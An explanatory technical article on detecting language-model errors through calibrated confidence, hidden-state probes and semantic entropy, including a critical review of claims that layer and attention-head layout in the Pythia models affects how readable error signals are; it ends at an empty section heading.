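# How a model's architecture affects whether its errors can be detected

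## What error detectors read and how they are scored

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers to factual questions usually read as fluently as its right ones, and the model often assigns them just as much probability, so neither careful reading nor a probability cut-off catches them reliably. A *confident error* is a wrong output to which the model assigns high probability. The more common term *hallucination* covers any fluent output that is false or unsupported by the given evidence, whatever its probability.

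An error detector scores each output for how likely it is to be wrong. Most detectors that work without outside help, such as a search engine, use one of three signals: the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the model's internal values as it generates them, or the disagreement among several answers to the same prompt. All three depend on the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers, its size, how it splits up text and, in the broad sense, the precision of its stored numbers. Changing the architecture to make a model cheaper or more capable may therefore also change how many of its errors a detector can catch.

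### One question, from text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" A tokenizer first splits this question into tokens, which are word pieces often three or four characters long. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers.

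Each layer updates every vector in two steps. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the question mark comes to depend on "capital" and "Connecticut". Then a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after any given layer is called a *hidden state*.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

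p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is complete.

Calibrated confidence is based on the model's output probabilities, while a probe uses a hidden state computed before those probabilities. A sampling-based detector can work from finished answers alone, but it requires the model to generate an answer many times.

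### Confidence and calibration

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Since every extra token shrinks the product, practitioners often average the log-probabilities instead, which here corresponds to about 0.88 per token. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this average but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

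*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right: of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of answers, n_m the number in group m, acc_m the share of that group that is right and conf_m its mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty answers have mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7; the other forty have mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.55. Then

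ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

Confidence misses accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that comes from the sixty overconfident answers.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised. It divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 sharpens it. An engineer fits T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled examples, which takes a fraction of a second once the model has produced its logits because T is the only parameter. On one 110-layer image classifier, this cut ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent. Dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so the model's top choice and accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier*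 (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish two meanings of "calibrated" for language models. A model has next-token calibration if tokens it gives probability 0.8 come next 80 percent of the time, and semantic calibration if answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. Semantic calibration is the kind that matters for catching errors. Models tend to be fairly well calibrated in both senses after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), but tend to lose some of that calibration through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning.

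### Why good ranking can go with bad calibration

To be useful, a detector needs to score errors above correct answers, but its scores don't need to be calibrated probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model could be right half the time and give 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its AUROC would be 1, because low confidence picks out its errors perfectly. But its mean confidence would be 0.97 against an accuracy of 0.5, so its ECE would be 0.47 with all answers in the top confidence group. A second model that gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time would have an ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help find errors.

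Such near-constant confidence occurs in practice. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested the probabilities that models give to multiple-choice labels. Many models that had gone through instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, put nearly all their probability on a single label whatever the question. If this near-constant confidence happens to match average accuracy, ECE looks excellent, so ECE alone is weak evidence that anyone can find a model's errors.

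Temperature scaling can change AUROC as well as calibration. It preserves the order of the candidate answers to one question, but it can reorder confidence across questions, and AUROC depends on that order. For example, if one question has three options with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has three with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the first question has the higher top probability. At T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question ranks higher.

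The effect can be larger for methods that sample answers, because temperature also changes which answers come up. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC of a sampling-based detector rose from 0.755 at the default temperature to 0.849 at the fitted one. The whole gain came from the detector, because the answers under test were produced by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token regardless of temperature.

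AUROC also doesn't show what share of flagged outputs are wrong, which depends on how common errors are. To use a detector, someone has to pick a threshold, which sets the *flag rate*, the share of outputs the detector marks for checking. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct answers. If 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 170, and 47 percent of those are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 107, of which 8 are real errors. The AUROC is the same in both cases, but in the second, more than nine-tenths of the answers a person checks are correct.

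### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property, here correctness, from hidden states, while the language model itself stays frozen. In its linear form it weights and adds up the numbers in one hidden state h:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Training a linear probe sets its weights w and offset b. Hidden states in the Qwen2.5 models used for *Grounding Probes* (2026) have 2,048 to 5,120 entries, so a linear probe on them has only a few thousand parameters.

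The labels come from questions with known answers. Orgad and colleagues let a model answer freely, compared each answer with the reference, marked it right or wrong and dropped refusals. The labels therefore belong to one model and its own mistakes. (Some tests use answers that the model did not write, which changes what a probe's score means.)

A builder must also choose which hidden states to read. A 36-layer model that processes twenty tokens produces 720 of them, and some are much more informative than others. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probe of Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.71 when it read the last generated token and 0.85 when it read the token that completes the answer ("Hartford" in the running example). The best score based on output probabilities reached 0.75, so the choice of token determined whether the probe beat it.

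How well a detector works also depends on which layer it reads, and no fixed rule gives the best layer for every model. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, read hidden states near the end of finished answers, using linear probes with a few trainable inputs added to the prompt. They found a median best layer of 25 out of 36 in one Qwen3 model and 57 out of 64 in a larger one. A study that reads both models at the same relative depth would therefore use a worse layer for at least one of them.

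Probes' high scores on familiar kinds of questions do not carry over well to new kinds. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical questions) and tested it on the third. AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets and found that they transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. Where a probe did transfer, it rarely detected errors better than the model's output probabilities did.

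Many probe studies leave out that last comparison. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong baseline from everything on the output side (the answer's text and form, token scores, agreement between samples, the prompt) and then added hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose by 0.004 when the model had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement; with the other model in the study, the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Still, a probe's standalone AUROC overstates how much access to the internals adds, and some researchers apply *confidence control*, a statistical step that removes from a probe's score any information already in the output probabilities.

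A successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from a hidden state, but not that later layers use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when the experimenters had distributed it through the data as random noise, unrelated to the model's task. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how extractable a property is from whether the model uses it, and testing the latter requires causal experiments. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about what the mere presence of information in a network can establish.

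Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral-7b-instruct and let the probe choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. The model's internal states therefore contained information about which answer was right that ordinary decoding did not use.

A probe can catch errors using a signal that merely correlates with them, at least while the questions stay similar. A probe that relies on an incidental cue fails when the cue is absent, which may partly explain the poor transfer. Simple probes also allow cleaner comparisons between models, because a probe with several layers of its own can compute the answer instead of reading it from the model.

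### Disagreement among samples

Sampling-based detectors assume that if a model's answer changes every time it runs, the answer is probably a guess. But a measure that compares strings would count "Hartford" and "It's Hartford" as disagreement, even though they mean the same thing.

*Semantic entropy*, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures the spread over meanings. The model first generates ten answers at temperature 1. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment: two answers share a meaning if, given the question, each implies the other. Next, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get a probability P(c) for each meaning c. When the probabilities are not available, a discrete variant simply counts answers, with similar results. The last step is the entropy:

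SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose seven of the ten answers name Hartford, two name New Haven and one names Bridgeport. By counting,

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers wrongly name New Haven, there is one meaning with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 nats. Ten correct answers would get the same score, so the method misses the error.

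Farquhar and colleagues try to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from bad data. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. The gap between semantic entropy and the probe might be smaller if the probe read the answer token, since Orgad and colleagues improved their probe a lot by moving it there.

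Repeated errors also seem hard to recognise from a model's internal activations. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to distinguish types of behaviour. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These figures measure sorting by type rather than error detection, but they don't suggest that a probe will catch the errors that sampling misses.

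A simpler related method, *self-consistency* or answer consistency, uses the share of samples that agree with an answer as the confidence in that answer, which is 0.7 for Hartford above. Müller and colleagues tested four confidence measures on long scientific answers and found that only answer consistency was well calibrated. The other three were the confidence that the model writes out in words, the probability that it assigns to "true" when prompted about its own answer, and a score built from token probabilities.

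Li and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT as checking whether the facts in one response agree with those in other responses to the same prompt. Like discrete semantic entropy, it can work from text alone, and it probably also misses errors that every response repeats.

### Access and computation

Researchers call a detector's access black-box if it can read only text, gray-box if it can also read token probabilities, and white-box if it can read hidden states. A company that rents out a model over the internet may offer only black-box or gray-box access, in which case its customers can't use probes, because probes need hidden states.

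| Detector | Access | Work beyond the answer itself | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Gray-box | Almost none | A held-out set, to fit one temperature |
| Linear probe | White-box | One dot product | Thousands in typical experiments |
| Semantic entropy, discrete variant | Black-box | Ten more answers and up to 90 entailment checks | None |
| Answer consistency | Black-box | About ten more answers, plus extraction of each final answer | None |

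The figure of 90 is the worst case, in which all ten answers differ and each of the 45 pairs needs a check in both directions. A probe adds far less computation. The dot product in *Grounding Probes* takes under half a millisecond, and running the language model accounts for nearly all the computation. If that model has just written the answer, most of the computation is already done.

Using fewer samples saves money but hurts calibration more than ranking. When Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25, AUROC barely changed, while calibration improved up to roughly ten samples and then levelled off. An older approach trains several separate models and compares their outputs. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) consider such ensembles unworkable at the size of language models.

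A probe can also replace sampling. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the question alone and combined its prediction with a measure of how hedged the wording was. On TriviaQA, this combination reached an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.797 when the entropy came from sampling. On PopQA, another question set, using predicted entropy lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01, so whether the probe is a worthwhile substitute seems to depend on the questions.

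### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether a design choice affects error detection, an experimenter has to change only that choice and hold the training, the task and the error rate fixed. Few studies do this, and most instead compare released models, which differ in many ways.

Training is the most obvious confounder. Some of the reasoning models that Müller and colleagues tested had the same collapsed token probabilities as instruction-tuned models, while others kept them spread out. The pattern varied with the company that made the model, not with its size or architecture. They suggest training as the likely cause but call this a guess based on observation. Even so, a difference in token probabilities between two of these models is probably not due to their architecture.

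A detector's score can also depend heavily on the task. Using the same probability-based detector on Llama 3-8b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 on mathematics and 0.61 on Winobias, a test of how models resolve pronouns. Few architectural effects are likely to be as large as this difference.

Error rate is the hardest to hold constant, because the changes that interest designers usually affect it. The flagging example above shows how a change in error rate affects a detector's usefulness, and it also affects ECE. Guo and colleagues found ECE below 1 percent on two datasets, but they noted that the networks made very few errors there and that miscalibration was about as bad as on other datasets relative to the error rate.

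Raw ECE can also mislead in comparisons between models, because two models may differ only in the overall scale of their logits, a difference that fitting a single temperature would remove. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares image models before and after temperature scaling, since differences in scale can hide real trends.

Guo and colleagues came closer than most to isolating the effect of capacity on ECE. They trained image classifiers on a single dataset, varying depth with the width fixed, then width with the depth fixed at 14 layers. ECE grew substantially in both series. But classification error tended to fall as the networks grew, so capacity and error rate changed together, and the researchers declined to claim that capacity caused the rise in ECE.

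## Layer and attention-head layout

A few whole numbers describe most of a transformer's layout. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of each hidden state. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel on separate slices of the hidden state. In a model with a width of 2,048 and 16 heads per layer, each head works with 128 numbers.

Designers usually choose the number of layers and attention heads for speed and accuracy. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, argues that these choices also determine whether a probe can find errors that the output probabilities don't reveal. The main evidence comes from a family of models that one group trained on the same text in the same order, which removes many of the confounders in comparisons between released models. This is a single paper by one independent researcher, and its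 results support a weaker claim than the title makes.

### How the measure works

Carmichael uses *observability* for how well a linear probe predicts a token's loss beyond what the model's confidence already predicts. The model predicts each next token in a set of Wikipedia articles. The article itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The loss at a position is

ℓ = −ln p(the token that actually comes next)

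Loss tends to be high wherever the model is unsure, so a probe could predict it just by picking up confidence. To prevent this, Carmichael first fits a linear regression that predicts loss from the top probability and the norm of the hidden state, which is its length as a vector:

predicted ℓ = a + b × (top probability) + c × (norm)

The residual is the actual loss minus the predicted loss. In the four models for which Carmichael compared fits, b came out near −5. With b = −5, an invented a of 5 and no norm term, four example tokens would look like this:

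| Top probability | Probability of the actual next token | Loss | Predicted loss | Residual | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.5 | +3.41 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.0 | −2.39 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 5.30 | 4.0 | +1.30 | 1 |

The label is 1 when the residual is positive, and the probe learns to predict it from the hidden state. A token with a loss of 1.61 gets the same label as one with a loss of 0.11, because the model was unsure on the first token and the regression expected a loss of 4. About half of all tokens get each label. The probe therefore gains little in training from learning that an unsure model makes more errors.

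The final score is a partial rank correlation on held-out tokens. Carmichael replaces the probe's scores, the losses, the top probabilities and the norms with their ranks. A regression then predicts the ranks of the probe's scores (s) and of the losses from the ranks of top probability and norm. Observability is the correlation between what the two predictions leave unexplained:

ρ = corr(rank s − predicted rank s, rank ℓ − predicted rank ℓ)

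A score of 0 means the probe adds nothing beyond confidence, and 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring the score, which is a correlation, gives the share of the remaining variation in loss ranks that the probe accounts for, about 8 percent for a score of 0.29 and 1 percent for 0.10. Carmichael measures many layers, reports the best one, and averages over seven probes that start from different random weights.

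A stricter version of the partial correlation, r_OC, also controls for the output of a small neural network with 64 hidden units, trained to predict loss from the model's last layer. If r_OC is positive, the probe is picking up information in a middle layer that this network couldn't recover from the last one.

Carmichael treats a ρ of 0.15 or less as a lost signal, because random and undertrained probes score near or below that level. The healthy range starts at about 0.21, a cutoff based only on where the higher-scoring group of models began. A model shows *observability collapse* when its ρ is below 0.15 and its r_OC is near zero.

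### What confidence control removes

On GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the probe's score has a rank correlation of 0.514 with loss. Controlling for confidence reduces this to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, this control removes an average of 60.3 percent of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8 to 75.8 percent. The top probability accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and also controlling for the norm changes nothing on GPT-2.

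So on this target, more than half of what a probe picks up is available from the output with almost no extra computation. That fits the small gains Li, Ma and Wang found when they added hidden states to a strong output-side baseline. Other researchers have begun to run similar checks. For example, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a probe's AUROC after regressing out five other variables.

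Carmichael removes confidence twice, once to build the labels and again to compute the score, but several checks make it unlikely that this artificially creates the correlation. Probes trained on shuffled labels average 0.014 on GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real probe. Fitting the regression on separate documents changes the score by at most 0.017 in the four models tested. Simple statistics of the hidden state, such as the share of active entries, score near or below zero on the same target.

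A bigger problem is that the top probability summarizes the output poorly. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.5 in two places, with the other half going to a single alternative in the first place and spread evenly over 1,000 tokens in the second. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the expected loss equals the entropy of the distribution, which is 0.69 nats in the first place and 4.15 in the second. Confidence control treats the two places as the same, so a probe that detects only how spread out the output is would get a positive score for information the output already contains.

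Carmichael tested this by adding the entropy of the next-token distribution as a third control. The score fell from 0.289 to 0.211 on GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's new score is about the same as the scores of models that had supposedly lost the signal under the standard controls. One of those models, Pythia 410M, fell from 0.107 to 0.035. The three models stayed in the same order, but much of the "healthy" signal in Qwen 7B was the shape of the output distribution.

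The r_OC results are more favourable to Carmichael. About half of GPT-2's signal remains after the last-layer control (0.140), and on Qwen 7B the result is stable when the control network grows from 64 to 512 units. But entropy is a sum over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, which a small network may estimate poorly, so some of the remaining signal could still be entropy even when r_OC is positive.

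### The Pythia suite

The central experiment uses Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for this kind of comparison. It has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model saw about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, in the same order. The group also trained a second copy of each size on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Carmichael measured all eight sizes, plus the deduplicated copy of the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

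| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Observability (ρ) | r_OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
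| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and all the others score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain the gap, because Pythia 1B is between the two low-scoring sizes and scores more than twice as high. The choice of layer to probe can't explain it either, because the 410M and 1.4B models score near 0.10 at every depth. Probes with their own hidden layer do slightly better on these two models, reaching 0.139 and 0.172 on test data, but these scores are still below the other runs' range.

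Differences in the training settings don't explain the split either. Biderman and colleagues used the same batch size, about 2.1 million tokens, for every model, although Carmichael writes that batch size and learning rate both scale with model size. Learning rates do differ, but Pythia 1B and Pythia 410M share a rate of 0.0003 and are on opposite sides of the gap. The 1.4B model was trained at 0.0002 and scores as low as the 410M.

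It is much less clear that the layout is responsible. In Pythia, the effects of depth and head count can't be separated, because the only models with 24 layers are also the only ones with 16 heads. Neither number has a steady effect on its own, since models with 32 or 36 layers and 32 or 40 heads also score well. To find out, someone would have to train, say, one model with 24 layers and 8 heads and another with 16 layers and 16 heads, keeping everything else fixed. Carmichael proposes this kind of experiment but hasn't run it.

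The statistical support is also thin. Carmichael's test counts how many of the 28 ways of picking two of the eight sizes would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Only one does, so p = 0.036, the lowest value the test can give with eight sizes. However, this treats the grouping as if someone had chosen it before seeing the scores. Only two pairs of Pythia sizes share both depth and head count (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B). If low scores were unrelated to layout, the two lowest-scoring sizes would still form such a pair with probability 2/28, or about 7 percent.

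Counting the deduplicated 1.4B model as a third case lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012. But Carmichael added a deduplicated copy only for a layout that had already scored low, so the lower p-value overstates the evidence. The deduplicated model does show that the result at 1.4B holds up in a second training run on somewhat different data. No other layout was checked this way at a fixed size. The seven seeds behind each score vary only the probe, so they don't measure how much a score would change if someone retrained the language model.

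The three low scores are within 0.006 of each other, which is probably partly luck. When Carmichael collected the data for Pythia 1.4B another way, the score was 0.127, and fitting the regression on separate documents gave 0.139. Both are still well below 0.208, the lowest score outside the group.

A low score can also mean that the probe had too little training data. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored about 0.15 when its probe trained on 150 to 450 tokens per unit of width, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael's standard budget of 350 gives Pythia 410M's probe about 358,000 tokens, while Qwen 0.5B's score jumped somewhere between 400,000 and 540,000. Carmichael states that the low-scoring models stay low at budgets well above the threshold. The evidence that too little data isn't the cause is stronger for Pythia 1.4B, because it has the same width as Pythia 1B and so gets the same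 budget.

### How the signal changes during training

Biderman and colleagues saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, so researchers can trace when a property appears. Carmichael ran the whole measurement procedure on ten snapshots each of Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a lower value means the model predicts text better.

| Training step | 1B: perplexity | 1B: ρ | 1.4B: perplexity | 1.4B: ρ |
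|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,424.9 | 0.315 | 1,660.9 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 136.3 | 0.314 |
| 4,000 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 40.3 | 0.254 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

The 1B and 1.4B models both start with observability scores near 0.30, so a model with 24 layers and 16 heads can carry the signal. Both lose most of it by step 16,000. The 1B model then recovers, while the 1.4B model recovers only briefly and ends at 0.106. The 1.4B model's r_OC falls from 0.113 at step 1,000 to 0.003 at the end, so the last-layer network can find almost all of the signal that remains. The 1.4B model has the lower final perplexity but also the lower observability score, so better prediction doesn't guarantee higher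 observability.

Carmichael concludes that the layout determines whether training preserves the signal or erases it. But by the scores in the table, both models would have counted as collapsed if training had stopped at step 16,000, and as healthy if it had stopped at step 64,000. Between the last two snapshots, the 1B model's score moved by 0.04 while its perplexity hardly changed. Because scores vary this much during training, the final snapshot of a single run is weak evidence about a layout, though the two 1.4B runs agree, which suggests that their low final score is not just chance.

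At the first snapshot, perplexity is above 1,400, so the models have learned very little about language, yet the observability of both is already at or close to its peak. The probe may be detecting something fairly simple at that stage, such as whether a common or a rare word is likely to come next, which may not be the signal it finds in a finished model. Carmichael found that four controls (top probability, entropy, word frequency, and how typical the hidden state is) together accounted for about 67 percent of the raw signal. Each control's share depended heavily on the order in which the controls entered the calculation.

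Nobody knows why only one of the two models recovers. One possible clue is that the probe's direction in GPT-2 is almost perpendicular to the directions in which hidden states vary most. The top ten of those directions capture only 3.7 percent of the probe's direction. Later training might easily overwrite a signal that accounts for so little of the variation, but Carmichael doesn't test this explanation.

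Carmichael uses the term *signal engineering* for designing training procedures that preserve or strengthen signals a monitor could read. The snapshots suggest intervening after the signal forms and before it fades. No one has yet trained a model this way to test whether it increases observability or how much it worsens perplexity.

A model that loses this signal may still hold other information that a probe can read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measures how often, across Pythia checkpoints, a probe can read the right answer from the hidden states when the model's output is wrong. A model's scores on the two measures need not rise and fall together.

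### Other model families

Layout alone does not determine observability, since models from different developers can have the same layout but different scores. Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but Mistral scores 0.313 and Llama scores 0.093. GPT-2 Medium has the same layout as the low-scoring Pythia 410M, with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024, but it scores 0.290 compared with Pythia's 0.105.

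These pairs differ in more than their training data. For example, Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel within each layer, whereas GPT-2 runs them one after the other. So the comparisons show that depth, heads and width don't determine the outcome, but not that training alone makes the difference. Carmichael accepts this, writing that the training recipe changes which layouts lose the signal.

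The Llama family is a second example of a sharp drop within a family. Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 layers and 32 heads, scores 0.286, while Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers and 24 heads, scores 0.091. No layer of the 3B or 8B model exceeds 0.12. The 1B and 3B models differ in layout, but also in distillation, meaning how the developer used larger models' outputs in training. Llama 3.1 8B comes from a different release, so we can infer little from these models about what caused the drop.

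In other families, observability changes little even when the layout changes a lot. GPT-2's four sizes range from 12 to 48 layers, but their scores all fall between 0.288 and 0.296. Qwen 2.5's scores range from 0.21 to 0.28 over six sizes, without a collapse. Changing depth or head count therefore doesn't generally cause the collapse seen in Pythia 410M and 1.4B.

Instruction tuning has little effect on observability in most of the models tested. Llama 3.2 1B's score goes from 0.286 to 0.285, and Mistral 7B's from 0.313 to 0.339. The exception is Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which rises from 0.215 to 0.312. Observability mostly survives even though instruction tuning can drastically change a model's output probabilities, which suggests that the differences between families arise in pretraining.

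The text used to train the probe may matter as much as the choice of model. Carmichael's scores come from probes trained on Wikipedia articles. Training and scoring the probe on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, gives −0.021 for Qwen 2.5 3B, −0.010 for Mistral 7B and −0.033 for Llama 3.2 3B. The large gap between Qwen and Llama disappears because both fail. Of the seven models tested, only Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini still scores well (0.223).

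Carmichael blames noisy labels, since web text is more varied than Wikipedia, and notes that a probe trained on Wikipedia keeps 45 to 75 percent of its score on C4. That is reasonable evidence that the signal exists in web text. It also means a developer who measured with the wrong text would conclude nearly every model had lost observability.

### How many errors the probe catches

In practice, a probe's value to a monitor depends on how many errors it finds that confidence misses. Carmichael measures this by letting each detector flag the same share of tokens and counting the errors that only the probe flags, as a percentage of all errors. An error here is any token whose loss is above the median, so half of all tokens are errors by definition, however good the model is. Many of them are places where the writer chose one reasonable word and the model expected another, which is very different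 from the model confidently giving a wrong answer.

At a flag rate of 20 percent, 14.9 percent of GPT-2's errors are caught by the probe but missed by confidence. For a detector that flags 20 percent of tokens at random, the figure would be 13.0 percent, so the probe's advantage over chance is 1.9 percentage points. At a flag rate of 10 percent, the advantage is 2.7 points (10.8 against 8.1).

The random figure is easy to derive. If confidence catches a share c of the errors, a random detector with a 20 percent flag rate finds a fifth of the rest:

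random catch = 0.20 × (1 − c)

A figure of 13.0 percent implies that confidence catches about 35 percent of GPT-2's errors. It can catch at most 40 percent, because it flags 20 percent of tokens and 50 percent of tokens are errors. The random catch therefore can't fall below 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percent, for any model. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose signal is supposedly lost, reach 11.6 and 12.0 percent. Their probes do no better than chance, as expected, but the best model in the comparison is less than three points above the 12 percent minimum.

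Using both detectors also means checking more tokens than using one. It would be fairer to compare the pair with confidence alone at a higher flag rate, particularly since Carmichael finds confidence more precise at every flag rate tested. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the extra errors the probe catches justify running it.

Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to actual questions. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini answered questions from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe alone caught between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of wrong answers at a 20 percent flag rate. The share was lower for Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6 percent) and MedQA (4.1 percent).

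The highest of these figures, 13.4 percent, is for Qwen on MedQA. Carmichael describes it as about one in seven of the model's errors, but did not calculate a random baseline for any of the question sets. The formula above puts the baseline for this result between 10 and 16 percent. Qwen got 40 percent of the MedQA questions wrong, so confidence could catch at most half of its errors, and a random detector would catch at least another 10 percent. If confidence were no better than chance, it would catch 20 percent of the errors and the random detector another 16 percent. The probe's 13.4 percent is within this range, so the result doesn't establish that the probe beats guessing.

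The clearest negative result is that the probe performs near chance on confident falsehoods, the errors that matter most. Among high-confidence answers to TruthfulQA, its AUROC for detecting false ones was 0.499 for Qwen, 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.568 for Mistral, although all three models have healthy observability. Carmichael sees this as a limit of the method, because a probe trained on next-token loss doesn't detect a false belief that the model has learned to repeat fluently. Semantic entropy tends to miss such errors too.

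### Later versions and independent evidence

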